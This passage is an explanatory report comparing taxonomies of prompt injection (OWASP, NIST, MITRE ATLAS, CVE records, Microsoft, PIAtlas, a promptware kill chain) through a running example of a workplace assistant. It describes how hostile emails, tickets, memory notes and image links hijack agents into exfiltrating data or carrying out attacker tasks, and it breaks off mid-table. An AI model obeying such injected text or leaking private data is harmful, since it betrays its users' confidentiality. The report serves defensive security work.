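**Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM09)** covers the search step. Many assistants convert each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieve the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Some attacks exploit this step without giving the model any instruction. For instance, an attacker may be able to reconstruct a text from its embedding, or a shared index may return one customer's documents to another because it has no built-in permissions.

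An attacker who manipulates the similarity search so that it retrieves a planted passage is exploiting a weakness covered by LLM09, while getting the model to obey an instruction in that passage falls under LLM01. If the passage contains a false delivery date but no instruction, neither entry fits well. Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05) fits better, because OWASP now extends poisoning to data that an application retrieves.

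**Improper Output Handling (LLM10)** is the failure to check what the model produces before another component uses it. OWASP puts input validation under LLM01 and output validation under LLM10. If a program runs the model's output as code or a database command, a successful injection can spread far beyond the conversation. The 2026 entry also covers display software that automatically fetches outside resources mentioned in an answer. This is the image route from Willison's trifecta. The assistant's reply includes an image address that contains private text, and the chat window sends that text to an outside server by loading the image. This can happen without Priya clicking anything or the assistant calling its mail connector. A company worried about exfiltration might overlook this entry, which is last on the list.

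### The list for agents

OWASP separates its two lists by the role of the model. The LLM list applies when the model is a component inside an application, and the agentic list applies when it is an actor with tools, memory between sessions and downstream consequences. Priya's assistant has all three, but it also routinely answers simple questions about documents, as a component would. For systems near the boundary between the two, OWASP advises reading both lists.

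Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01), the first entry on the agentic list, covers attacks that redirect an agent's goal, including its plan and choice of steps. Injected text is the obvious way to do this, so ASI01 overlaps heavily with LLM01. The two differ in what the attack changes. A web page that makes the model answer with a single word of approval alters one output, and LLM01 describes it adequately. OpenAI's Atlas demonstration is an example of goal hijacking, because the browser agent dropped the out-of-office reply and carried out another task from start to finish.

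The sixth entry, Memory & Context Poisoning (ASI06), covers the lasting corruption of information that an agent stores and later relies on. It includes false facts as well as instructions, so it is broader than the part of LLM01 that deals with memory. If the note that Priya's assistant saved from a hostile ticket reads "always copy this address on replies", both entries apply. If it contains only the false statement that Northgate has agreed to a later date, ASI06 applies and LLM01 probably doesn't.

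Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07) covers messages between agents that an attacker can forge, intercept or alter. *Input threats*, from OWASP's AI Exchange project, likewise lists forging or altering structured agent messages as a separate threat from prompt injection. Priya's assistant works alone, so ASI07 doesn't apply to it yet, but it would if Northgate's purchasing agent began to negotiate delivery dates with it directly. Signed messages would then stop a stranger from posing as Northgate's agent, but they wouldn't stop the real agent from reading a hostile web page and passing on its instruction in a valid message. The assistant would then receive an indirect injection from a source it has good reason to trust.

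The remaining entries include Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02), Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03) and Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09), in which a person relies too readily on an agent's proposals.

### Placing the assistant's risks

The table gives one reasonable placement of things that could go wrong for Priya.

| What happens | LLM list (2026) | Agentic list |
|---|---|---|
| A line in the buyer's email changes what the assistant does next | LLM01 | ASI01 |
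| The assistant copies internal chat into a message to an outsider | LLM02; also LLM03 if nobody had to approve it | ASI02 |
| Search returns a file that Priya isn't allowed to open | LLM09 and LLM02 | ASI03 |
| An instruction saved from a ticket affects the next day's session | LLM01 | ASI06 |
| Priya approves a draft with a wrong delivery date | LLM07, Misinformation | ASI09 |

A single attack can fall under several entries. The buyer's email might contain an injection (LLM01) that leads the assistant to send private chat messages (LLM02) through a mail connector with more freedom than it needed (LLM03). All three labels are correct because the first describes a cause, the second an outcome and the third a design flaw. This overlap can help a security team, since each label suggests a different fix, but it complicates counting incidents by category, as OWASP did for the first time in 2026.

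### The ranking and the incident record

Earlier editions ranked the risks by a vote among practitioners. For 2026 OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Rock Lambros, who led the edition with Steve Wilson, names the four sources in RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection* (2026). CVE (the standard catalogue of publicly known vulnerabilities), GitHub's security advisories and OSV (a database for open-source software) record software flaws. AIAAIC collects reports of harm involving AI.

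The vote received about 75% of the weight and the incidents about 25%. Respan describes the split as a precaution against one year of imperfect data overturning the consensus. Prompt injection came first in the vote but 12th by incidents, so it would have dropped off the list on incidents alone.

OWASP can't simply have averaged those two positions. Prompt injection would then score 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75, and Sensitive Information Disclosure would take first place with about 2, since Invicti and Citadelo both report that the vote and the data fully agree on it. Presumably OWASP weighted some underlying score in which prompt injection's lead among voters was large enough to keep it in first place.

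Lambros says roughly 29 people voted in the survey, whereas Invicti describes the vote as the judgement of hundreds of practitioners, and OWASP (2026) says that hundreds of experts contributed to the edition. Both figures can be right if most contributors wrote and reviewed text without taking part in the survey, but then about 29 people's answers would account for three-quarters of the weight.

Lambros also reports how well the two rankings match, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

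κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The result was 0.20, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the data are compatible with both no real agreement and a moderate amount. The interval is probably this wide because the comparison covers only a dozen or so categories, so collecting another thousand incidents wouldn't narrow it much.

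OWASP attributes prompt injection's low count to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti goes further and takes the low count as a sign that the defences are working.

This could be true, but the incident count can't establish it. A rare attack would produce as few recorded incidents as a common attack that defenders usually stop. To tell them apart, OWASP would need figures on blocked attempts, or a comparison between well-defended and poorly defended companies. The explanation also has to account for Sensitive Information Disclosure, which still ranks high by incidents even though companies have fought it for much longer. Invicti's version is hard to reconcile with OWASP's advice to assume the model will be fooled.

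Lambros argues, more convincingly, that the databases undercount prompt injection because they were designed to count something else. A CVE record describes a specific flaw in a specific version of a product, but with prompt injection there is often no faulty version and no patch, and the vendor may not agree that anything is broken. The attack is also hard to notice, because a model that follows a hostile instruction doesn't crash or produce errors. It produces a fluent answer, which monitoring software treats as normal operation.

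One objection is that misinformation fits a CVE record even less well, yet it ranked near the top by incidents and near the bottom in the vote. This is probably because AIAAIC records news stories about harm, and a chatbot's false answer can become one. An injection that quietly forwards a spreadsheet is not a numbered software flaw and usually doesn't make the news. When it does come to light, the person classifying it may well file it under disclosure or excessive agency, depending on how much weight they give to the result.

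OWASP's web list has a sounder basis for comparing risks than its LLM list. The current web edition uses data on more than 2.8 million applications, so OWASP can calculate what share of tested applications had a given flaw. It can't calculate a similar rate from the LLM incidents, because nobody knows how many assistants were running or how many of them attackers targeted.

Another OWASP publication, a report on the state of agentic AI security, makes it harder to dismiss prompt injection as a theoretical worry, but its evidence comes mostly from coding agents. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) explains that the report's 2025 edition catalogued plausible threats, while the new one cites vulnerability records, vendor advisories and breach reports for nearly every category. Coding agents make up 28 of the 53 agentic projects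 that OWASP tracks. They run commands on a developer's machine, so attacks on them provide little evidence of how often anyone attacks an assistant that reads mail and tickets. The article's opening example belongs under Supply Chain rather than prompt injection. It is a compromised version of LiteLLM, a software package that many agent frameworks depend on, which people downloaded nearly 47,000 times in the three hours it was available.

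Lambros advises companies to spend first on risks where the vote and the incidents agree, rather than budgeting by rank, and then to adjust for their own exposure. Excessive Agency is a good candidate, since it rose from sixth place to third with support from both. For Priya's company, that means tightening what the mail connector can send, and to whom, before buying another filter. Those limits are worth having regardless of where prompt injection ranks.

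## What NIST, MITRE ATLAS and vulnerability records cover

Companies can use OWASP's lists to decide which risks to look at first. Other bodies classify the same attacks for other purposes. The US standards agency NIST defines terms, MITRE catalogues what attackers do at each stage, and vulnerability databases record individual flaws in named products. Microsoft has its own scheme for classifying the ways AI agents fail.

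### NIST: what the attacker wants and what the attacker controls

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Its purpose is to give later standards and practice guides a common vocabulary. Its use is voluntary, and the report presents it as a starting point.

NIST presents this March 2025 edition as the final version of guidelines from January 2024, with a reorganised section on generative AI and a new index of attacks. It was still the current edition in December 2026, when NIST's page for the document by Vassilev and colleagues listed no successor. The page did carry a June 2025 notice about an error on page x, where the index starts, so anyone copying identifiers from the index should check them against the body of the document.

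For generative AI, the taxonomy first sorts attacks by objective:

- **Availability:** the attacker wants to stop other people from using the system properly.
- **Integrity:** the attacker wants the system to do its job wrongly, in a way that suits the attacker.
- **Privacy:** the attacker wants restricted information.
- **Misuse:** the attacker wants to get around the owner's limits on what the system may produce.

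It then sorts them by capability, meaning what the attacker can control. An attacker with query access can send messages to the model, while one with resource control can change documents or web pages the model reads while running. The remaining capabilities, control of the training data and control of the model itself, matter less for a company that buys a finished assistant.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish direct from indirect injection by the access the attack needs and by who carries it out. The system's primary user carries out a direct attack, which needs query access. A third party carries out an indirect attack, which needs resource control, and the primary user is often the victim. This handles the pasted email better than a definition by route, which would class the injection as direct even though the user isn't the attacker.

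NIST's definitions separate prompt injection from other hostile prompts, but its index does not. Vassilev and colleagues use "direct prompting attack" for anything hostile that a user types, and "direct prompt injection" only when the user's text is combined with instructions from someone with more authority, such as the developer. Jailbreaking a model that has no such instructions is therefore an attack but not an injection. The index puts the whole group under "Prompt Injection" (NISTAML.018), so a company that counts incidents by that identifier would count jailbreaks too.

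### NIST's three harms from indirect injection

Indirect injection has its own identifier, NISTAML.015, and Vassilev and colleagues divide it by the harm it does.

An availability attack makes the assistant slow or useless. The injected text might make it do a long task before every answer, treat a tool as forbidden, or garble its output so that the next program can't read it. The loss of a tool could be hard to notice. If a ticket made Priya's assistant treat searching the mailbox as forbidden, she would still get an answer about Northgate, but it would leave out everything Northgate had written.

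Integrity attacks include false summaries, suppressed sources and recommendations for fraudulent products. They also include hijacking an agent to carry out the attacker's task instead of, or in addition to, the user's. The resignation letter in OpenAI's browser demonstration is an example.

Privacy attacks obtain information in two ways. The injected text can make the model leak data from a connected source, for example by forwarding mail, or coax information out of the user during the conversation and then pass it on. The inventory of Priya's assistant has no row for the second kind, because the private data comes from Priya. A company could therefore still be exposed to this kind of attack after disconnecting every confidential data store.

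The division works well for stating what went wrong, but less well for finding out how it happened. Under integrity, Vassilev and colleagues list techniques such as hiding the injected text, poisoning the documents that retrieval searches, and making an injection spread itself by email. An attacker can use all of these to steal data too, so someone whose company worries about theft and who reads only the privacy part will miss them. The categories also overlap, and NIST itself describes one attack as a blend of integrity and privacy.

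"Resource control" is too broad for a multi-source assistant. It covers both a stranger who publishes a web page and a customer who types a sentence into a payment reference that ends up in the finance database. All six pairs in Priya's inventory, where untrusted text can meet private data, therefore get the same label, resource control with a privacy objective.

Vassilev and colleagues give agents about half a page. They say that agents are vulnerable to both kinds of injection, that agents' tools add risks such as running an attacker's code, and that research on agent security is at an early stage. This description was fair in March 2025 but is now dated. They mention that some agents have memory, but the index has no entry for attacks on it. NIST's scope also excludes failures without an attacker, such as OWASP's example of a job applicant who triggers an instruction by accident.

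### MITRE ATLAS: the stages of an attack

MITRE, a US non-profit that runs several security catalogues, maintains one called ATLAS for attacks on AI systems. (It is unrelated to OpenAI's Atlas browser.) ATLAS sorts attacks by tactic, which is the attacker's goal at a given stage, and then by technique, which is how the attacker achieves it. A single incident usually involves several techniques in sequence.

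ATLAS is growing quickly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a project with companies including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase helped update and expand it with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies. ThreatConnect's *CAL 3.15.4 Release Notes* count 16 tactics, 97 techniques and 58 sub-techniques in version 5.5.0, but MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, so any count will soon be out of date.

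**Prompt injection (AML.T0051).** MITRE D3FEND, a sister catalogue of defences that reproduces ATLAS's entries, lists three sub-techniques. *Direct* covers an attacker who is a user of the model, and *Indirect* covers text or media that the model takes in through a separate channel, such as a database or website. *Triggered*, which MITRE added in autumn 2025 according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), covers prompts set off by a user's action or an event in the victim's environment. The prompt may already have been in that environment for some time.

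The third sub-technique is defined by timing and the other two by channel, so one injection can fit both the third and one of the others. A hostile email that sits in Priya's mailbox until she asks about Northgate is indirect by channel and arguably triggered by her question. The same is true of most injections against an assistant that reads its sources only when someone asks a question. The "triggered" label is more useful for agents that start work by themselves, for instance whenever a new ticket arrives.

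**Retrieval.** ATLAS treats retrieval both as a route for attacks and as a target for theft. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* (AML.T0099) covers content that an attacker places where an agent's tool will find it, perhaps written so that common queries return it. The content may be an injection or just false information, so this entry covers what OWASP's LLM list splits between prompt injection and data poisoning.

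MITRE ATLAS's *Data from AI Services* (AML.T0085) covers attackers who use a company's own assistant to collect its data. One sub-technique covers databases built for retrieval, and another, *AI Agent Tools*, covers data that the agent's tools fetch from other services. According to ATLAS, an agent may be able to reach sources that its users can't open. Priya's assistant avoids this because each connector uses her own permissions, unlike an assistant that searches everything through one powerful service account. *AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting* (AML.T0098) lists sources where employees leave passwords, including shared drives, code repositories, email and chat.

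MITRE ATLAS divides *AI Agent Context Poisoning* (AML.T0080) into two sub-techniques. *Memory* covers notes that carry over into future sessions. *Thread* covers instructions that last only for one conversation, though that conversation can run for a long time and include several people. If Priya's company put its assistant into a team chat channel, one poisoned thread could affect everyone in the channel, and deleting the saved notes wouldn't help.

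**Tools and exfiltration.** MITRE ATLAS's *AI Agent Tool Invocation* (AML.T0053) covers getting an agent to use any of its tools. The narrower *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* (AML.T0086) covers attackers using tools that can write something, such as an email, a document or a customer record, to send private data out "as part of a seemingly legitimate action". An image that the chat window loads automatically involves no tool call, so a leak by that route needs a different entry.

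ATLAS also gives each technique a maturity level. "Realized" means someone has observed it in real attacks, and "demonstrated" means it has worked in research or controlled settings. The levels below come from two unofficial copies of the catalogue, PromptRiskDB and insidejob. The examples are separate events.

| ATLAS technique | Tactic | Maturity | Example with Priya's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
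| LLM Prompt Injection | Execution | Realized | A line in a ticket changes what the assistant does |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning | Persistence | Demonstrated | The assistant saves a hostile instruction as a note |
| Data from AI Services | Collection | Demonstrated | Someone uses the assistant to gather internal chat messages |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Exfiltration | Realized | The mail connector sends private text to an outsider |

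The maturity level for context poisoning looks out of date. insidejob's copy of the entry, *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, lists it as only demonstrated, but Microsoft (2026) reported in February that a growing number of companies were using it for advertising. These companies put hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking a button opens the user's assistant with text that tries to make it remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft classified this under both AML.T0080 and AML.T0051. Either the copy is old or the official level hasn't been updated. Either way, a company that used the maturity filter to exclude everything not yet "realized" would miss an attack already in commercial use.

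MITRE is now adding the same attacks to ATT&CK, its much better-known catalogue of attacks on computer networks in general. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) announces AI-focused techniques in version 20, released on 13 October. 三村 (2026) reports in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* that these include prompt injection and exfiltration through AI agents. A security team that already sorts its alerts by ATT&CK can now include injections without adopting a second catalogue, but the same event may get two different MITRE labels.

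### How a flaw in a hosted assistant enters the public record

Unlike ATLAS, which covers kinds of behaviour, a vulnerability record describes one flaw in one product. The record has a CVE identifier and usually a weakness class from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) for the type of mistake, along with a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

CVE-2025-32711 concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant much like Priya's. Microsoft issued the record itself, since CVE lets vendors number flaws in their own products. In its one-sentence description, Microsoft attributes the flaw to "Ai command injection" and states that it let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Microsoft reserved the number on 9 April 2025 and published the record on 11 June, according to the copy at GCVE (2025), a European vulnerability database.

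Copilot runs only on Microsoft's servers, so the record carries the tag "exclusively hosted service" and has only a dash in the affected version field. The catalogue can therefore record a flaw without listing a faulty version, despite Lambros's doubts. But the public mostly depends on the vendor to report such flaws, because outsiders can't compare two releases of a hosted service to see what changed.

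### The weakness class

MITRE's CWE list covers prompt injection under *CWE-1427*, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", which MITRE allows people to assign to real vulnerabilities. It applies when a product builds prompts from outside data in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing that data from the developer's instructions.

Microsoft didn't use it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, shows that the record listed CWE-77, command injection, in August 2025. The original record now lists CWE-74, the general class for injection flaws, including SQL injection. CWE-74 covers failure to neutralise "special elements" in some output, such as a quotation mark that ends a database value early. This describes prompt injection poorly, because an ordinary polite sentence can do the damage.

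CWE-1427 is closer, but it still attributes the weakness to how the developer constructed the prompt, which suggests that better construction would fix it. If David C is right about how LLMs work, careful construction can only make a successful injection less likely.

The choice of class affects what researchers can count. GCVE's page for CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, lists only 19 vulnerabilities, the newest from August 2026. One is a flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools that let an injection bypass a request for the user's consent. Another, CVE-2024-3303, let an attacker use prompt injection to read private issues in GitLab, a platform for software projects. Both records name the affected versions in the usual way. A search by CWE-1427 finds both of these but misses the Copilot flaw. This supports Lambros's view that OWASP's incident data undercounts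 prompt injection, at least for anyone who relies on the weakness class to find it.

### The severity score

Microsoft scored the Copilot flaw 9.3, which is "critical". The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, scored it 7.5, which is "high". Both rated it as easy to exploit over the network, without an account or any action by the user, and as seriously harmful to confidentiality. The scores differ because Microsoft, unlike the NVD, also recorded a low harm to integrity and a "changed" scope, meaning that the flaw affected something beyond the component that contained it.

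The arithmetic in CVSS 3.1 shows how much each disagreement matters. The score combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how much harm results. Both bodies get the same value for the first part:

E = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.9

The second part starts from the harms to confidentiality, integrity and availability, each worth 0.56 if high, 0.22 if low and 0 if none:

H = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − i)(1 − a)

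For the NVD, H is 0.56. With an unchanged scope, the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.6, and the score is 3.6 + 3.9 = 7.5.

In Microsoft's rating, H is 1 − 0.44 × 0.78 ≈ 0.657. A changed scope requires a different formula, which here gives about 7.52 × (0.657 − 0.029) ≈ 4.7, and multiplies the total by 1.08. The score is therefore 1.08 × (4.7 + 3.9) ≈ 9.3.

The NVD's score would have been 8.2 if it had agreed with Microsoft only about integrity, and 8.6 if it had agreed only about scope, so the disagreement about scope affects the score more. The flaw stayed inside one component if the mail and files that Copilot reads are part of Copilot, but it crossed a boundary if they are separate systems with their own permissions. The record doesn't include either body's reasons, but Microsoft's rating, which treats the flaw as crossing a boundary, seems better for a multi-source assistant because its connectors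 are meant to reach into other systems.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA added a third severity assessment, which uses categories instead of a number. It recorded no known exploitation, said that attackers could automate the attack, and rated the technical impact "total". The change history at Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that CISA had first rated the impact "partial". The weakness class also changed after publication, and the other two severity assessments differ by 1.8 points. Anyone who cites a score for an injection should therefore say who assigned it and when they looked it up.

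Even an agreed score would leave out most of what Priya's company wants to know, including which source the hostile text came through, which other sources were exposed, and whether anything stayed in memory afterwards. An injection works only some of the time, but a "Low" attack complexity rating doesn't show this, and the record has no success rate. The base score is the same for a company that connected one folder of public brochures and for one that connected every mailbox. CVSS has optional metrics for local circumstances, but each company has to fill those in itself, which requires an inventory of its sources.

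The record also includes an automated estimate, from a system called EPSS, of the chance that someone will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. In November 2026 the estimate was about 7%, higher than for 94% of vulnerabilities. It is hard to see what a customer should do with that number, because Microsoft's entry indicates an official fix and only Microsoft runs Copilot's servers. These tools were built to help people decide which software to patch first, but customers of a hosted assistant mostly decide which connectors to switch on.

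### Microsoft's failure modes for agents

In April 2025 Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, published a taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems. It classifies failures by whether they affect security or safety, and by whether they are new with agents or already existed but become more serious with them. The taxonomy lists agent impersonation among the new security failures, and memory poisoning and indirect injection (which Microsoft calls cross-domain prompt injection) among the existing ones.

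The taxonomy starts from what can go wrong with a system, so it also covers failures without an attacker, such as an agent that misunderstands its instructions. Engineers can use it at the design stage, before any incident has occurred. In one case study, the red team used an email to plant an instruction that an email assistant with a memory later acted on. That case is close to Priya's situation, and closer than anything in NIST's half page on agents.

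The labels "new" and "existing" will become outdated because they describe the history of the field. They also don't help a company choose a safeguard, because it has to deal with memory poisoning in the same way under either label.

### The four schemes compared

The last column gives the labels for one event, in which a hostile email gets Priya's assistant to send internal chat messages to an outsider.

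| Scheme | Main axis | Purpose | Labels for the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | Attacker's objective and capability | A common vocabulary for standards | Indirect prompt injection, privacy compromise |
| MITRE ATLAS | Stage of the attack | Tracking and imitating attackers' behaviour | Indirect prompt injection, then exfiltration via tool invocation |
| CVE, CWE and CVSS | Product, type of mistake and severity | Tracking and prioritising individual flaws | CWE-1427 or CWE-74, with a score, if the vendor publishes a record |
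| Microsoft's failure modes | Security or safety, new or existing | Finding weaknesses while designing an agent | Cross-domain prompt injection |

The labels don't match one to one. ATLAS uses two techniques where NIST uses one attack and one objective. Converting NIST labels to ATLAS requires adding information about how the data left, which is lost when converting ATLAS labels to NIST. A company that wants only one set of incident labels should therefore probably record the ATLAS techniques and add a separate field for the names of the sources involved.

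## Classifying attacks by how the text is built and by the stage reached

Suppose two hostile emails each get Priya's assistant to send internal chat messages to an outsider. One imitates a notice from the application, and the other gives a plausible business reason. Both emails get the same NIST labels and the same MITRE ATLAS labels, because none of those labels describes the wording, but a filter might catch one email and miss the other. To learn what a filter must recognise, the company needs a scheme that sorts attacks by construction, meaning how the text gets the assistant to comply.

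Damianakis and Psounis offer such a scheme in their survey and call it PIAtlas (unrelated to MITRE ATLAS or OpenAI's browser). They deliberately leave out delivery, the attacker's goal and the search method (how the attacker came up with the text). An instruction in a photograph attached to a ticket therefore gets the same class as the same words typed into the ticket.

### The six classes of PIAtlas

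Damianakis and Psounis derive the classes by holding the attacker's request fixed and asking what else in the text the attacker can change to make the model comply. The request might be, for example, that an email assistant send meeting notes to an outside address.

Damianakis and Psounis treat the model's handling of an instruction as six decisions. The first three are what the text says, who it came from, and whether it contains an instruction that outranks the ones the model already has. The other three are whether there is good reason to comply, whether the request suits the current setting or role, and what shape the answer should take. This simplifies how models behave, and they don't suggest that a model has six matching components. Each decision depends on a different part of the text, and each part corresponds to one class of attack.

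| Class | What the attacker changes | Model property it exploits | Defences aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Manipulation | The instruction itself | Models learn to follow instructions and separate them poorly from data | Detecting drift from the user's task; training the model to rank instructions by source |
| Structural Spoofing | The apparent source | Models learn to trust the tags and layout of a conversation | Marking off untrusted text; keeping instructions and data in separate fields |
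| Obfuscation | How legible the text is to inspection | Models can read encoded, translated or reworded text that filters and safety training rarely cover | Decoding text before checking it; flagging unusual strings |
| Social Engineering | The reason to comply | Models pick up a susceptibility to social pressure from human writing, and training makes them helpful | Training against persuasion; verifying authority outside the prompt |
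| Scenario Framing | The situation, meaning the world or role | Models are good at role play, and their compliance depends on the assistant role they learned | Training for the same behaviour in every frame; limits on personas |
| Output Coercion | The form of the response | Models learn set response formats and tend to continue what they have begun | Checking outputs; restricting who can supply the start of a response |

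The six classes contain 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. A technique is one way of changing the part in question. Social Engineering, for example, includes claims of authority, emotional appeals and urgency. Sub-techniques are the recognisable forms a technique takes in published attacks.

A class applies to a stretch of text, so one attack can have several. Most of the hard cases depend on which part the words change. A message that claims authority in ordinary prose is Social Engineering, but one that makes the same claim with a fake system tag is Structural Spoofing. Damianakis and Psounis count white text on a white page as delivery because it hides the words only from people. Invisible characters that reach the model's input count as Obfuscation.

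A command with no disguise or justification counts as Instruction Manipulation. Every injection contains some instruction, so nearly every attack gets this label (about 99% of the labelled benchmark attacks), and it does little to tell attacks apart. The other five labels are more informative.

The defences in the table don't include limits on what an assistant's tools can do. These limits work the same way for every class of attack. If Priya's company follows the advice from OWASP and the NCSC to put those limits first, it will mostly need construction labels for choosing and testing filters, or for comparing models.

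### Whether six classes are enough

Damianakis and Psounis call the six classes a heuristic approximation and say that other counts are possible. One could merge Social Engineering and Scenario Framing, at the cost of losing the difference between a reason to comply and a changed situation. They would add a class only if it met four conditions:

1. It works through a mechanism that no existing class covers.
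2. It can't become a technique of an existing class without changing that mechanism.
3. It recurs in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents.
4. Some kind of defence targets it that differs from the defences for the existing classes.

They would merge two classes if models turned out to make both decisions as a single decision, or if every technique in one class also fit the other without changing how it works.

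The fourth condition would exclude a new mechanism that nobody has learned to defend against, even though that is the mechanism a security team would most want to see listed separately. The condition makes sense if the classes are mainly for organising defences, but then the number of classes partly depends on what defenders have built so far.

The rules also exclude several things that researchers often present as new. Damianakis and Psounis treat an injection stored in an assistant's memory or hidden in a tool's description as a familiar construction in a new channel. This is consistent with their axis, but it means PIAtlas can't distinguish a hostile note in memory that the assistant reads every day from a web page that it reads once.

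### How reliable the labels are

Damianakis and Psounis applied the taxonomy to 8,663 attack texts from public datasets. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, assigned the labels and quoted the words that justified each one. The first author then labelled 300 of the texts without seeing the model's labels or where each text came from.

They compare the two sets with the F1 score. It combines precision P, the share of the model's labels that the author also gave, with recall R, the share of the author's labels that the model found:

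F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For techniques, P was 0.90 and R was 0.94, which gives 0.92. For classes the score was 0.97.

Exact matches were less common. The model and the author chose the same set of classes for 87% of the texts, but the same set of techniques for only 56%. Texts often contain three or more techniques, and one extra or missing label prevents an exact match. Counts of attacks by class should therefore be fairly dependable, but a count of any one technique could be noticeably inaccurate.

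A bigger limitation is the use of only one human annotator, who also co-wrote the taxonomy. The scores show that a model given the written rules applies them much as the annotator did, but not whether two analysts who had no part in writing the rules would agree with each other. Companies that want to share incident labels need that kind of agreement. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that they couldn't measure it, and they have released the labels and prompts for others to check.

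They also tested whether the texts would group by construction without using the labels. They converted 4,663 of the texts into embeddings, grouped similar ones, and compared the groups with the labels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Agreement was 0.36 with an ordinary embedding and 0.51 when they instructed the embedding model to represent rhetorical strategy instead of topic. Grouping the texts by source dataset gave an agreement of 0.40.

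An attack's text therefore reflects how the attack was built, but only imperfectly. Texts from different datasets almost never ended up in the same group, even when they had the same technique labels. The groups seem to reflect each dataset's writing style as well as how its attacks work.

### What the comparison of 44 schemes shows

Damianakis and Psounis also tried to map the 1,488 categories in 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes to PIAtlas. They could map 779 (52%) to at least one construction class. The other 709 belong to other axes, such as delivery, goal, stage or the attacker's access to the model.

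This helps to explain why results from different schemes are so hard to combine. The label "indirect" doesn't describe an attack's wording, so someone has to go back to the attack itself to tell whether it also counts as "role play".

Schemes that classify attacks by how the text is built divide them differently, with one listing 29 techniques and another listing five. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts 16 of the 37 attack papers it reviews under "manual template", which covers almost any wording a person might write. Of the 29 schemes that Damianakis and Psounis compare in most detail, only eight have a category for Structural Spoofing. MITRE ATLAS has one, but the NIST and OWASP schemes do not.

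PIAtlas uses "payload" to mean only the part of the text that states the attacker's request, whereas Wang and colleagues use it to mean the whole injected text. A statistic about payload length could therefore refer to the length of either.

All 1,488 categories fit into the six classes, which Damianakis and Psounis offer as evidence, though not proof, that six are enough. I think this evidence is somewhat weaker than they suggest.

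They did the mapping themselves and knew the literature when they derived the classes, so this wasn't a blind test. Their rules also guarantee part of the result. Every attack gets a class, because a text that passes no other test counts as Instruction Manipulation. A seventh class would appear only if they judged that some category worked through a part of the text they hadn't listed. Published categories also describe known attacks, and future ones may work differently.

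### Injection as the first stage of an intrusion

Construction describes the moment when the text wins the model over. It doesn't describe what happens afterwards, which can matter more for an assistant with a memory and a mail connector. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, sort attacks by how far they get. A kill chain is a security team's term for the sequence of steps in an intrusion, and "promptware" is their name for prompts that behave like malware. Their chain has seven stages:

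1. **Initial access:** hostile text enters the model's context. This is the stage they call prompt injection.
2. **Privilege escalation:** the text gets the model to do something that its training or the developer's instructions forbid. They equate this with jailbreaking.
3. **Reconnaissance:** the model, now following the attacker's text, finds out which files, tools and other agents it can reach.
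4. **Persistence:** the text survives beyond a single run of the model.
5. **Command and control:** the assistant keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker.
6. **Lateral movement:** the attack spreads to other agents, applications or users.
7. **Actions on objective:** the attacker gets the result, such as stolen data or an unauthorised payment.

They divide persistence into two kinds. A hostile email in Priya's mailbox has retrieval-dependent persistence, because it affects the assistant only when a search returns it. A hostile note in a memory that the application loads into every conversation has retrieval-independent persistence, because it affects the assistant whatever she asks. The distinction is useful for cleaning up after an attack, since the second kind can affect conversations unrelated to the original message.

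"Prompt injection" has a narrower meaning here than in most other schemes. For Brodt and colleagues, initial access is complete once the text is in the context, even if the model ignores it. Under the definition Damianakis and Psounis use, the attack succeeds only if the model's response achieves the attacker's objective. Two teams could therefore classify the same ignored email differently, one as a successful injection and the other as a failed one.

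The argument for the longer chain starts with how much damage an attack can do. An SQL injection usually affects a database, while a prompt injection can use whatever the application has permission to use. Brodt and colleagues find it closer to script injection, in which an attacker gets an application to run hostile code. They also assume that some hostile text will always get in. If so, a company should put part of its effort into the later stages, such as by requiring approval before the assistant saves a note or by limiting which tools it can call at each step of a task. They find that defences for the later stages have received much less attention than defences for the first two. They list seven for the final stage, but only three each for command and control and for lateral movement, and none for reconnaissance.

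To show that the chain isn't only theoretical, they map 36 incidents and research demonstrations from February 2023 to January 2026.

| Period | Cases | Two or three stages | Four stages | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
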